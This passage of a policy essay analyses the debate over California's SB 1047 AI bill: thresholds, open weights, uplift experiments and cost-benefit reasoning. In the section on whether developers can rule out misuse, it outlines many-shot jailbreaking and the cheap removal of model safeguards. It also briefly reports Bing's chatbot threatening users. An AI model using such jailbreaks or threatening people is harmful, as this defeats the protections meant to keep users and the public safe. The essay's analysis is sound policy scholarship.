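Li predicted that the bill would "deal a death knell to academic AI", but she acknowledged in the same article that academic models were below the threshold. She worried about what would happen if governments invested enough in university research for academics to train much larger models. She also asked how universities would teach students without access to suitable models and data, but none of the duties the bill placed on developers restricted data sharing.

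The bill would have covered a private university that spent over $100 million on computing for a single model, but it is less clear that it would have covered a state university. A developer had to be a "person", and the bill's definition of "person" ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that it left out public bodies. This makes Li's claim about the public sector especially doubtful.

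A university able to spend $100 million on training a model could probably also afford to write a protocol and pay for an audit, and its model could be as dangerous as a company's. Marcus made a similar point about businesses, telling Li that companies able to spend that much on training are "not exactly" little tech.

Li called for more public investment in AI research. The bill took a modest step in that direction with CalCompute, a planned public computing service that was still unfunded, but she did not mention it. The final text also gave academics with expertise in AI two of the nine seats on the Board of Frontier Models and reserved another for the open-source community.

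The remaining threat to universities was indirect. Few of them can train a very large model, so they depend on companies to release one.

### Was the threshold arbitrary?

Li treated the bill's threshold as met by either heavy use of computing or a training cost of $100 million. The bill's definition, as quoted in July by the law firm Orrick (2024), required a newly trained model to meet both conditions. The bill therefore covered fewer models than her wording implied.

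Li's claim that the threshold was arbitrary was better supported. Kohler traced the bill's computing figure, 10^26 operations, to President Biden's executive order on AI. But the European Union had set a comparable threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, and no experiment had shown that models became dangerous at either point. The Assembly committee acknowledged that models trained with 10^26 operations might be harmless, and that one trained with 10^25 might some day be capable of a critical harm. Its answer was to let a state body revise the computing figures from 2027.

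An earlier version of SB 1047 shows why it is difficult to base a law on what a model can do, even though that would seem more sensible. It let developers avoid most of the duties if they could show, before training began, that a model would lack hazardous capabilities. The Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The committee agreed that the exemption was confusing and removed it. With a computing threshold, a company can know in advance whether the law applies, because it knows roughly how much computing it is going to buy.

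The dollar figure Li criticised was there largely to protect the people she was worried about. According to Brookings, the bill originally counted only computing power, and its drafters added the cost test so that cheaper computing would not gradually bring smaller companies under the bill. The figure was a poor measure of danger, since a model that cost $99 million to train could be as harmful as one that cost $101 million, but it was a fairly good measure of who could afford to comply.

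### Bias and deepfakes

Li was right that the bill did not address bias or deepfakes, and the August amendments did not change that. Whether this was a fault depends on what else the state was doing. According to Kohler, Wiener answered that other bills addressed many of these problems. Newsom signed several bills on AI in elections and entertainment that September.

Covering deepfakes and discrimination in SB 1047 would also have strengthened Li's other objections. People can make deepfakes with models that cost far less than $100 million, and small systems can discriminate too. Regulating the developers of all such models would have placed duties on many of the start-ups and academics she wanted to spare.

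Bengio, who supported the bill, also used an example that it almost certainly would not have covered. To show that releasing a model can be irreversible, he described an open-source model that people were using to generate child sexual abuse material on a massive scale. The example is powerful because the developer's terms of use forbade this and nobody could recall the model. But SB 1047 was written for larger models and a different kind of harm.

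Marcus also complained, fairly, that Li had no concrete proposal for preventing mass casualties or large cyberattacks. She set out some aims for a better law, such as support for open-source development and uniform rules, but did not say what a developer should have to do about a model that could help someone build a weapon.

### Would companies have stopped releasing open weights?

Li's concern about open-weight models does not depend on her mistakes about the kill switch. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban a customer or correct a fault. Once it releases the weights, it can do none of this for copies that others run. The bill's final text did not require companies to shut down copies they no longer controlled, but it still required reasonable care over what others might do with the model. Companies that released their weights would therefore have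 found that standard harder to meet.

Brookings noted that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer that knew this could hardly tell a jury that it had relied on the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. It could not pass the risk on through a licence either, because the bill's final text voided any contract that would "shift that liability to any person or entity" in exchange for using the model.

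A cautious company might then have kept its largest models private, including some that were safe, because it would have borne the legal risk of releasing them while much of the benefit went to universities and start-ups that paid it nothing. Researchers who wanted to examine the models' inner workings would have lost access, even though the bill placed no duties on them. Safety might also have suffered, since the Assembly committee noted that independent experts cannot examine closed models in this way. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes a letter in which Meta, a leading publisher of open weights, warned that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses". Meta had an obvious interest in saying so, but it was also one of the companies that would have decided whether to keep releasing such models.

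There are two good replies. In one, Brookings makes the same point about negligence law as Ramakrishnan and argues that the bill would have discouraged releases only to the extent that it went beyond developers' existing duties. It did go somewhat further, by giving the attorney general new powers and requiring companies to keep detailed records of their tests, which could become evidence against them.

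Bengio replied that openness is not always good. He described himself as a lifelong supporter of open source, but he thought that a democratic process, not the most reckless company, should decide how much risk is acceptable. He also admitted that for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise". On this view, the law should keep a model's weights private if the model could really help someone cause mass casualties and its safeguards cost $2.50 to remove.

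This answers Li's objection for dangerous models but not for safe ones. A developer would have had to decide which kind it had before any court had ruled on what reasonable care meant for open weights. Universities would have lost little if tests could reliably tell the two apart. Otherwise, a company's lawyers might have advised against releasing either.

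## Ng's and LeCun's objection to regulating AI models at all

Ng and LeCun rejected the bill's whole approach, whereas most of Li's objections concerned particular provisions, and a better-drafted bill could have met many of them. Ng thought the law should regulate the uses of AI rather than the models, and LeCun thought it should not regulate research and development. Neither man was likely to support even a milder version of the bill if it still placed duties on the people who build models.

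### Motors, blenders and bombs

In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter to readers of his company's newsletter, Ng (2024) distinguished a technology, which is a tool for solving many problems, from an application, which is a use of that tool to meet a particular need. His example was the electric motor, which might go into a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. This might reduce the number of guided bombs, but it would also eliminate blenders and dialysis machines.

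Ng argued that safety is "a property of applications, not a property of technologies", a point he credited to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A regulator can examine a blender and decide whether it is safe, but can't decide by examining only the motor. Similarly, a bank and a fraudster impersonating it might ask a model for exactly the same persuasive email, and nothing in the request would show which of them was asking.

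Many of the bill's opponents took a similar view. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Google, Meta, OpenAI and several trade associations predicted that the bill would hamper innovation by regulating how companies develop models instead of the harm people do with them. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called for laws that held "bad actors directly responsible". But not everyone in the open-source world agreed. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, thought the bill misunderstood how people develop AI, but he said its aim of making developers more accountable was "definitely in line" with positions Hugging Face had taken (Goldman, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, 2024).

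Ng's motor comparison makes SB 1047 sound harsher than it was. He imagined a manufacturer that is liable whenever anyone misuses its motor, however careful the manufacturer has been. The bill would have made developers liable only for breaking their own duties, and it excluded harm from information that was easy to find elsewhere. A bomb-maker can buy a motor almost anywhere, so a similar exclusion would probably have protected the motor's manufacturer from liability.

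### Can a developer rule out misuse?

Ng also argued that nobody knows how to build a model that other people cannot adapt to harmful ends. He wrote that open-weight models have no known defence against fine-tuning that removes their training to refuse dangerous requests. Closed models are vulnerable to "jailbreaks", prompts that get around their safeguards. He gave the example of many-shot jailbreaking, which Cem Anil of Anthropic and his collaborators had described. The attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an AI assistant answers harmful questions, and the model then becomes more likely to answer a real one.

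Ng was right about the technology, but the final bill required reasonable care rather than a guarantee, as Lin noted in *California's AI safety bill is under fire* after the legislature passed it. Ng was still making the argument on 29 August, when he wrote in TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024) that a pencil manufacturer cannot guarantee that nobody will use its pencils to write illegal speech.

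His evidence also weakens his own argument. If anyone can strip a model's safeguards, then once the model is public, only the law and the difficulty of the crime can keep a criminal from using its dangerous abilities. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* raised the possibility that developers could comply only by not releasing such models. It also quoted Zvi Mowshowitz's answer that if the bill stopped releases, that was "a sign that they should have been stopped".

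Ng made a better argument in a second letter, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024). He imagined a developer who releases a model with safeguards that seem reasonable. Years later, when opinions about AI have changed, a jury decides that the safeguards were not reasonable. Courts are supposed to judge care by what people could have known at the time, but jurors who know that a disaster happened tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee.

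Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed to a related danger in a comment on the *Open Letter* that asked Newsom for a veto. He predicted that companies would copy each other's precautions, because trying a new approach to safety would expose them to more liability.

Both are reasonable worries about negligence law, but neither supports Ng's distinction. A law requiring hospitals to take reasonable care when using AI would also leave the final judgement to a jury.

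In the same letter, Ng attacked the threat of perjury charges and the planned Frontier Model Division, which he thought lobbyists might capture. The August amendments removed both. In TIME, he agreed that dropping the perjury provision and adding dollar thresholds had made the bill "less bad", but he still called it harmful. In July, he had told Goldman that he had discussed the bill with Wiener and did not feel the changes so far had addressed his concerns.

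### "Hypothetical risks"

After the August amendments, Ng told KQED for *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* that he did not think California could make AI safer by "regulating hypothetical risks of the technology rather than concrete risks of actual applications". He also asked whether start-ups should spend their money on products or on lawyers, auditors and consultants to guard against "purely hypothetical risks".

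The first remark combines the distinction between technology and applications with the one between hypothetical and real risks, and the two do not always coincide. Using AI to build a biological weapon would be an application, but in 2024 it was still hypothetical. The ease of removing a model's safeguards was a fact about the technology, and Ng himself presented it as well established. A law against using AI to design a pathogen would therefore be consistent with Ng's distinction between technology and applications, but it would still address a hypothetical risk.

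Nathan Calvin told KQED that people could support the bill without believing in scenarios where an AI "wakes up" and kills everyone. He said it was enough to worry that hackers or foreign states might use AI to bring down critical infrastructure. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Why California should lead on AI regulation* (2024) accepted that there were good bills against present misuse but argued that future harm still needed to be prevented.

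In TIME, Ng called for research into "what might still be unidentified harms", followed by laws against the harmful applications. Researching first and legislating later makes sense for a service that a company can change or withdraw, but it is riskier for open-weight models, because thousands of people may have copies by the time researchers identify a danger.

### Where the principle works and where it fails

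Ng's principle works well when the harm depends on the setting. Suppose a general-purpose model gets one drug dose in a thousand badly wrong. In a quiz app this hardly matters, but in a hospital it could kill someone. The developer may not know that the hospital is using the model. The hospital, however, can have a pharmacist check every dose, and a medical regulator can test the model and those checks together. A single standard for the model would be too strict for the quiz app or too lax for the hospital.

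It also suits the two examples Ng praised in TIME. One was a bill to let victims of deepfake pornography sue, which the US Senate had passed unanimously in July. The other was the Federal Trade Commission's action against fake product reviews. In both cases the harm comes from a particular use, and the person responsible often has money or a business to lose.

Testing a model also has limits. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help an electricity company repair its systems or help a hacker break into them. A test can measure how many flaws the model finds, but whether the model makes the grid safer depends on who gets access to it and how quickly the company makes repairs.

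The principle works much less well against criminals. Attacking a power grid and releasing a pathogen are already serious crimes, so another law against doing them with AI would add little. It probably wouldn't deter a hacker working for a foreign government or someone prepared to kill thousands of people.

Lawmakers often deal with this problem by regulating something the criminal needs. Since 2006, American shops have had to keep cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine behind the counter and record who buys them, because people can make methamphetamine from it. Making methamphetamine was already illegal, but shops are easier to find than secret laboratories and more likely to obey the law. The few companies able to spend $100 million on training a model are even easier to find. The comparison supports regulating models only if they give criminals substantial help, which has to be determined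 from evidence rather than from Ng's principle.

Theft is another difficulty for regulating only applications. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights, possibly before the model has any application, only the developer could have prevented it. SB 1047 would have required developers to protect their models against theft, and a law about applications has no obvious equivalent.

The principle also doesn't fit harm that comes from a model's own actions, since there may be nobody who chose the harmful use. The bill's definition of critical harm covered such cases. In April 2024 the policy analyst Dean Ball mocked an early version of that provision as "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law" in *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*. Marcus took the possibility of such harm seriously in *Dear Fei-Fei* and listed it among the dangers for which Li had offered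 no remedy.

After the veto, the Center for AI Policy's *Letter to the Editors of the Financial Times Re* (2024) objected more broadly that advanced AI is a general-purpose tool, so it is hard to confine to one industry. An AI agent that can write software, send messages and spend money might cause harm in an industry that no regulator had classified as high-risk.

Ng did not follow the principle strictly. In his second letter he said he would welcome standards for watermarking AI-generated content, and whoever builds or runs the generator would have to add the watermark. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, written after the veto, Ng (2024) called for more transparency about AI models. Neither proposal is limited to a particular application, though he may have meant both to be voluntary.

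### A better reply to the problem of criminals

Ng could answer that a law on applications can work even if criminals ignore it, because it can place duties on the businesses that criminals have to get past. Willison (2024) quoted a proposal by Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, to regulate AI in high-risk areas such as "healthcare, criminal justice, and critical infrastructure". A state could similarly require electricity companies to repair known flaws in their software, and companies that sell custom DNA to check each order for dangerous sequences.

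Such rules would help no matter which model the attacker used. It could be one that cost $99 million to train, which SB 1047 did not cover, or one from a foreign developer that California could not realistically punish.

He could also say that an autonomous agent is an application, because somebody connects a model to an email account or a company's computers and sets it to work. The law could make that person responsible for supervising it.

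This is a good reply, although Ng proposes nothing of this kind in his letters or his TIME article. Its main weakness is that defenders have many targets to protect, including small utilities with few security staff. Defenders would also need to know what the newest models can do, so somebody would still have to test them. And when a company runs an agent on its own computers before releasing it, the developer is also the user, so a law on applications would regulate developers anyway.

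### LeCun's case for leaving research alone

In a post of 12 July, LeCun called Ng's reasoning an "excellent argument" against an "ignominious" bill that would "essentially kill open source AI" (reproduced in Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*). LeCun also had his own reasons, which predated the bill.

One argument was that dangerous AI was a long way off. In *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, Muehlhauser (2016) preserved a Facebook post that LeCun had labelled as not really serious. In it, LeCun called an AI apocalypse extremely unlikely and put any risk of one at least a few decades away. He thought it would take "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes", like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can switch off. In the years before the bill, he often argued that language models, which learn mainly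 by predicting text, lack the understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan that a truly intelligent machine would need.

The car comparison is less reassuring than he intended. Cars have good brakes partly because the law requires them, and SB 1047 would similarly have required developers to be able to switch their models off.

LeCun also saw no point in regulating research and development, because he thought it would only reduce the knowledge people could use to make AI better and safer. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with AI risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun called the proposal a new wave of "obscurantism", though he favoured "regulating products that get in the hands of people". When SB 1047 was before the legislature, he mocked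 the letter by posting "Pause AI … legislation", as Albergotti (2024) reported in *The brewing storm over California’s AI bill*.

SB 1047 did regulate development, since its duties began before training, but those duties applied only to extremely expensive models. A scientist could have published a new algorithm or training method without taking on any duty under the bill. The bill put one kind of openness at risk, the release of the largest models' weights.

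Releasing weights is also hard to classify under LeCun's distinction between research and products. Researchers used Meta's open-weight Llama models, but businesses also built products on them. Publishing such a model makes it available to anyone who wants it. His distinction would therefore seem to allow a safety assessment before release, even though it rules out duties that start before training.

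In June, LeCun warned that start-ups and academic work on large models both depended on open-source AI. If companies stopped releasing models, he wrote, "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die," which seemed "pretty apocalyptic" to him. Lovely (2024) quotes him in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, a critical account of the opposition.

This would have been an exaggeration even if large companies had reacted as he feared. The open-weight models available in 2024 were below the bill's threshold, so start-ups and universities could have kept using them and adopted any later model that cost less than $100 million to train. They would have gradually fallen behind as the best closed models improved. That would have been a real loss, especially for researchers who study the most advanced systems, but most start-ups would have survived.

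### LeCun and the AI companies' employees

In September, LeCun again argued that the danger was far off, after Hinton endorsed the statement in which employees of leading AI companies warned of severe risks. LeCun said on X that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, VentureBeat reported two days after the statement appeared. He blamed their "inexperience", their "naïveté on how difficult the next steps in AI will be" and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead and their ability to make fast progress".

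LeCun's wording fits the employees much better than it fits Hinton, although VentureBeat presented this as a clash between the two men. Hinton had worked on neural networks for longer than LeCun and no longer had an employer whose lead he could overestimate. LeCun's explanation therefore omits the fact most awkward for him, that Hinton and Bengio, two researchers as experienced as he was, shared the employees' concern.

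LeCun's criticism of the employees has some merit. People at an ambitious company hear a lot of optimism about its plans, and many own shares that would gain value if those plans succeeded. But these employees may also have seen unreleased models that outsiders had not. LeCun explained why they might be mistaken but did not show that they were, and AI has since advanced much faster than his post implied.

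Slow progress would not have addressed all of the employees' concerns either. A model might help someone make a biological weapon while remaining far below human intelligence overall. LeCun's argument was stronger against the fear that AI would escape human control, because that plausibly requires a system that can plan and act over long periods.

### The academics' statement

In early August a group of academics published a statement against the bill. CalChamber (2024), which also opposed the bill, reported that the signatories were professors from seven University of California campuses, and postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from those campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California. They predicted that the bill would harm research by discouraging companies from releasing open models. They also objected to the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting and 'capability'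 assessment", and described the bill's public benefits as "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical".

The academics had a good case about forecasts, since there were no past AI catastrophes to count. Testing what a model can do is closer to ordinary science, because researchers can give it a set of problems in virology or computer security, count the correct answers and let others repeat the test. It is much harder to work out how much a high-scoring model would help a real attacker, who also needs materials, practical skill and luck.

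Representative Zoe Lofgren made a milder version of this objection in her letter to Wiener that month. CalChamber quotes her as saying that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that the bill relied on federal guidance that did not yet exist. In the letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats published, she also cited a new federal report that advised the government to monitor open-weight models for emerging risks but not to restrict them for the time being. Monitoring models requires assessing what they can do, so anyone who dismissed all capability assessment as unscientific would also have had to reject the report's alternative to restrictions.

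The academics also predicted that the bill would "hamper economic dynamism" and weaken California's position in AI. No state had tried such a law, so they had no past cases to draw on either. Their prediction of economic damage therefore called for caution too, if uncertainty was a reason to distrust predictions of catastrophe.

### Three different reasons to oppose the bill

Li, Ng and LeCun all defended open-source AI and feared that the bill would discourage it. Li, however, wanted legislation and offered to help improve this bill. Wiener could have answered much of her article by exempting open-weight models and justifying the threshold better. Those changes would also have removed LeCun's fear for start-ups, but he would still have objected to regulating AI development, and Ng would still have said that the bill was wrong to regulate models.

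LeCun signed the *Open Letter* to Newsom under his title at New York University, and its signatories said they were "all for thoughtful regulation" grounded in evidence. Like Ng, he could support rules for products. But Ng's principle would rule out a law like SB 1047 even if models became far more dangerous, because a powerful motor is as much a general-purpose technology as a weak one. LeCun argued that the danger was distant, which would no longer be a reason to wait if the danger came closer.

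Ng and LeCun also relied on assumptions that are hard to combine. In his joke about the car, LeCun assumed that competent engineers would keep their machines under control, while Ng's evidence was that even the best engineers could not stop people from getting around a model's safeguards. LeCun might have replied that future systems would have a different, safer design, but that would not have helped with the models the bill covered.

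Ng and LeCun also differed in how much they claimed to know. In his second letter, Ng complained that developers could not be expected to list the harms a model might cause when even leading researchers were unsure what those harms were. If he was right, LeCun had little basis for being so confident that the danger was far away. Ng was less cautious after the veto, when he said that regulation should rest on "science, not science-fiction".

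## The evidence on catastrophic harm and on the cost to innovation

Newsom had little research to go on in September 2024. He could have read an international review of the dangers of AI, two experiments on planning biological attacks, and the safety ratings that AI companies gave their own models. The only material he had on how much the bill would hinder innovation was a six-page set of slides and many letters that made confident claims.

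### Could AI help someone plan a biological attack?

The broadest review was Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, an interim report published in May 2024. Governments had agreed at an AI safety summit in Britain to support it, and 75 experts with differing views contributed. The senior advisers included both Russell and Arvind Narayanan, one of the two computer scientists Ng credited with the idea that safety is a property of applications.

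The experts found no strong evidence that existing AI systems could help people develop biological weapons. But they added that future large-scale threats "have scarcely been assessed and are hard to rule out".

The relevant measure here is what researchers call "uplift", the help a model gives an attacker beyond what a search engine could already find. In January 2024, two research groups published attempts to measure it. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at RAND in which 12 teams of three people played attackers and wrote plans. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per person. Four teams had only the internet, while eight could also use one of two language models from summer 2023. Specialists in biology and security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

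The teams with a language model averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52, so the models gave no visible help. None of the plans was good enough to carry out. But with so few teams, the exercise could have detected only a large effect. The published scores imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so the models might have improved the plans by as much as 0.8 points or worsened them by as much as 1.2.

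A team's members seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. An extra team, whose members were skilled at getting around safeguards, wrote the best plan. Mouton and colleagues attributed this to the team's careful reading of published research, not to the model.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger experiment, with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the biologists got a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions. On average, participants with GPT-4 scored higher for accuracy than those without it, by 0.88 points out of 10 among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain each one. OpenAI still thought the model might help experts, and warned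 that 100 participants were enough to detect only very large effects.

Neither experiment tested whether anyone could do the laboratory work. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) argued against treating the two results as conclusive and said they were more useful for designing better studies. A governor could fairly infer that the models of 2023 gave attackers little extra help with planning, but he had little basis for conclusions about the larger models that the bill would have covered, because they did not exist yet.

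Mouton and colleagues counted 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, or about 0.02%, and the median biological attack killed nobody. Such attacks have been rare partly because they are difficult, so the record is a poor guide to how common they would be if AI made them easier.

### Hacking, loss of control and the companies' own ratings

The findings on cyberattacks were similar. According to Bengio's interim report, the systems of early 2024 could break into a very insecure website on their own but failed at attacks that required planning over many steps.

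The experts also considered "loss of control", a future in which people can no longer restrain AI systems that are causing harm. They broadly agreed that existing systems posed no significant risk of this, but disagreed about future ones and had no agreed way to settle the question. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it improbable but serious enough to deserve attention.

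This is much more guarded than the August letter, in which Bengio and colleagues said "confidently" that the risks were probable enough to justify precautions. The two documents are compatible, because the experts were mostly assessing existing systems and the letter was about the next generation. But the signers were relying on their own judgement, without a scientific consensus behind them, as Bengio must have known.

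The companies also rated the risk of their own models. Anthropic put its 2024 models at level 2 of its safety scale, which covers models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but offer little practical help beyond what a search engine provides. OpenAI rated risk as low, medium, high or critical. In August 2024 it rated GPT-4o low risk for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. On 12 September, 17 days before the veto, it rated its new model, o1-preview, medium risk because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI's rules still allowed it to release a medium-risk model.

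The change from low to medium was some of the most direct evidence that the danger was growing while Newsom was deciding, but it was not independent, since OpenAI had written the scale and rated its own model. One might expect a company to rate itself leniently, which makes a worse rating more believable, but a company can also gain prestige from a model powerful enough to worry about.

According to Kohler, Anthropic said that its work with biodefence and cybersecurity experts showed a trend towards serious misuse, "perhaps in as little as 1-3 years".

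### What would the bill have cost?

Both sides were just as sure about how the bill would affect innovation. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI claimed companies would leave California if the bill passed, while Wiener told reporters that it was "not going to in any way impede innovation". In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had called the bill's requirements "not onerous".

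The California Chamber of Commerce based its warning that parts of the AI industry would close or leave on Encina Advisors' slides, *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024). Encina called the potential loss "difficult" to quantify and did not estimate it. Instead, it listed what California had to lose. Investors had put $27.4 billion into AI start-ups in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2023, and workers in one "AI-related industry" had paid about $1.86 billion in state income tax.

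These figures measure only the size of the industry, so they don't show how much of it the bill would have cost California. The "AI-related industry" is also much broader than AI. It is the official category for research in engineering and the physical and life sciences, excluding biotechnology and nanotechnology, and it had about 111,000 workers in California. Encina also miscalculated a rise in capital gains tax from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as 32%, when it was 132%.

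Encina Advisors expected developers to leave because they would be uncertain about their liability. Quoting the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, it asked whether the $100 million threshold would include researchers' salaries or the cost of data. The bill counted only computing, at average cloud prices. Encina had a better argument about jailbreaks. If attackers could get around the safeguards of every leading model, a developer might be unable to vouch for its own. That is a reason to fear the law but not to leave, because moving away would not have helped.

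No one in the debate seems to have carefully estimated what compliance would cost. To suggest the scale with invented figures, if five developers each needed 40 extra employees at $500,000 a year each, the total would be $100 million a year. This leaves out what worried opponents most, such as models that companies would decide not to release and start-ups that nobody would found. Those losses are hard to measure even afterwards.

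The predicted damage to innovation was therefore as unverified as the predicted catastrophic harm. Ng's complaint about "purely hypothetical risks" and Newsom's preference for demonstrable ones applied equally to the predicted exodus of companies. If anything, the evidence on harm was better, since researchers had run experiments. The opponents' case was stronger in one respect, because some of the burden on companies, such as the yearly audits, was certain.

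### How the choice depended on whom one believed

When the evidence is this thin, a decision can depend almost entirely on whose judgement one trusts. A law is worth having, in purely financial terms, if:

*yearly probability of a catastrophe × share of the harm prevented × size of the loss > yearly cost of the law*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage, and the law would prevent 10% of that damage and cost $100 million a year. The law would save $10 billion per catastrophe, so it would break even at a 1% annual probability of catastrophe.

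Suppose that one camp of experts puts the probability at 5% a year and the other puts it at 0.01%. The law saves five times what it costs if the first camp is right, but only a hundredth of what it costs if the second is. A governor who can't tell which camp is right might average the two estimates, weighted by how much he trusts each camp. If he gives the worried camp a weight of *w*, his own estimate is 5*w* + 0.01(1 − *w*) per cent, which reaches 1% when *w* is about 0.2. He should sign the bill if he gives the worried camp more than about 20% of the weight, even if he thinks that camp is probably wrong.

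The answer changes a great deal with the other assumptions:

| Invented assumptions | Break-even probability per year | Weight needed on the worried camp |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1% | 20% |
| A catastrophe costs $1 trillion | 0.1% | 2% |
| The law costs $300 million a year | 3% | 60% |
| The law costs $1 billion a year | 10% | The law fails at any weight |
| The law prevents 1% of the harm | 10% | The law fails at any weight |

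The last two rows show how a governor could have agreed with Hinton and Bengio about the danger and still vetoed the bill. He might have believed Li about the damage to research and start-ups, or doubted that companies' own tests would catch much. The law would also have cost more than it saved if the worst it could prevent was the smallest cyberattack that counted as a critical harm, one causing a $500 million loss. Preventing 10% of that loss saves $50 million, so a law costing $100 million a year would lose money even if such an attack happened every year.

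The calculation puts a price on deaths, and it doesn't work for human extinction, because a loss that large makes even a tiny probability outweigh everything else. It also treats the probability as fixed, although the models were improving quickly. And it omits the value of the incident reports and test records that the law would have produced, which would have helped the next governor choose better numbers.

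Other omissions favour a veto. A state that rejects a bill can pass a better one a year later, so the fair comparison is between a law now and a law next year. Waiting a year adds little risk if the danger is a decade away. The sum also includes losses anywhere in the world, while a governor answers to Californians, who might have borne much of the cost of protecting everyone else.

### How much evidence should come before a law?

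Some experts object to putting a probability on such events. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in their book *AI Snake Oil* that it was "not meaningful" to estimate the risk from artificial general intelligence, because there are no past data to check the estimates against. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes this view as one of several calls for stronger evidence before governments act. Another came from Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, who told Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models.

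Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should present 5% as a measurement. But a governor has to sign a bill or veto it. Even if he never puts a number on the risk, a governor who vetoes a bill because it would hurt innovation is assuming that the danger is small, that the law would do little to reduce it, or that it is safe to wait.

Li belonged to this group too. In a 2024 essay, she and 16 other researchers argued that governments should adopt "highly committal policy" only for risks that "meet a high evidentiary standard". Casper and colleagues replied that waiting may not produce the evidence. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study the harms that are easiest to measure. And a dangerous system can have an excellent record until it fails. The space shuttle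 Challenger completed nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986.

Their solution was to separate "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from "process" rules, which govern how they go about it, for example by requiring them to keep records or report incidents. They accepted that weak evidence can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but thought it was a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Without a legal requirement, a company may prefer not to record a danger, since its opponents can use the record in court.

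SB 1047 contained both kinds of rule. Casper and colleagues listed 15 goals for process rules, and the bill had close equivalents of at least eight, including risk assessments, published safety plans, whistleblower protection, incident reports and court comparisons of rival companies' precautions. But the bill also banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which is a substantive rule. The lack of evidence was therefore a fair objection to the ban on release but a much weaker one to the reporting duties.

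Casper and colleagues were less careful about cost. They called the risk of giving some companies unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the risks from AI, but did not measure it. Their comparison with the tobacco industry is also imperfect, because tobacco companies were casting doubt on deaths that had already happened, and in 2024 nobody had yet died in an AI catastrophe.

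They also criticised the essay for leaving out its authors' business interests. Five of the 17, including Li, a co-founder of World Labs, had ties to companies that AI laws might affect. Those ties are a good reason to want disclosure, but they do not make the essay's argument wrong.

Li and 19 co-authors published a fuller version of their position in the journal *Science* in July 2025, and this time disclosed her role at World Labs. Three of the 20, including Li, had just led Newsom's expert working group on AI. They still wanted evidence to guide policy, but they now warned that industries such as tobacco and fossil fuels had used demands for evidence to justify inaction. They proposed that governments encourage testing before release, monitor harm afterwards, protect outside researchers who look for flaws, and require large AI companies to disclose their safety practices and test results.

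By then, Li's group and Casper's held quite similar views. Both wanted laws that would make companies disclose more, and Li's co-authors thanked Bengio for helpful discussion. But the two groups still differed over thresholds. Casper and colleagues defended cost and computing power as perhaps the only workable measures until governments could test models well, while Li and her co-authors warned against relying on those measures absolutely, much as she had in 2024.

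The *Science* article also suggested that governments could address the disagreement about timing with "if-then" rules, which set out in advance what will happen if certain evidence appears. For instance, a law might require stronger safeguards once a test shows that a model lets students match trained biologists on a dangerous task, though this depends on someone running the test. People who expect that result next year and people who expect it in 2050 could both accept the rule, since it imposes little burden until the evidence arrives.

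### The forecasts after 2024

In August 2024, Bengio and colleagues predicted that the need for the bill would be clearer within a year, and that catastrophic risks might emerge within years rather than decades.

The leading developers became more worried within that year. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft and against misuse for biological and other weapons. It could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established that it was. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "high" risk in biology, also as a precaution, without definite proof that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Less than a year earlier, its highest risk rating in this area had been medium.

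These decisions support the four's claim about where AI is heading and Anthropic's own forecast of one to three years, but they are not evidence that anyone has carried out or even attempted an attack. They also complicate the case for a law, because both companies strengthened their safeguards when no law like SB 1047 was in force, although a less careful company might not have done so.

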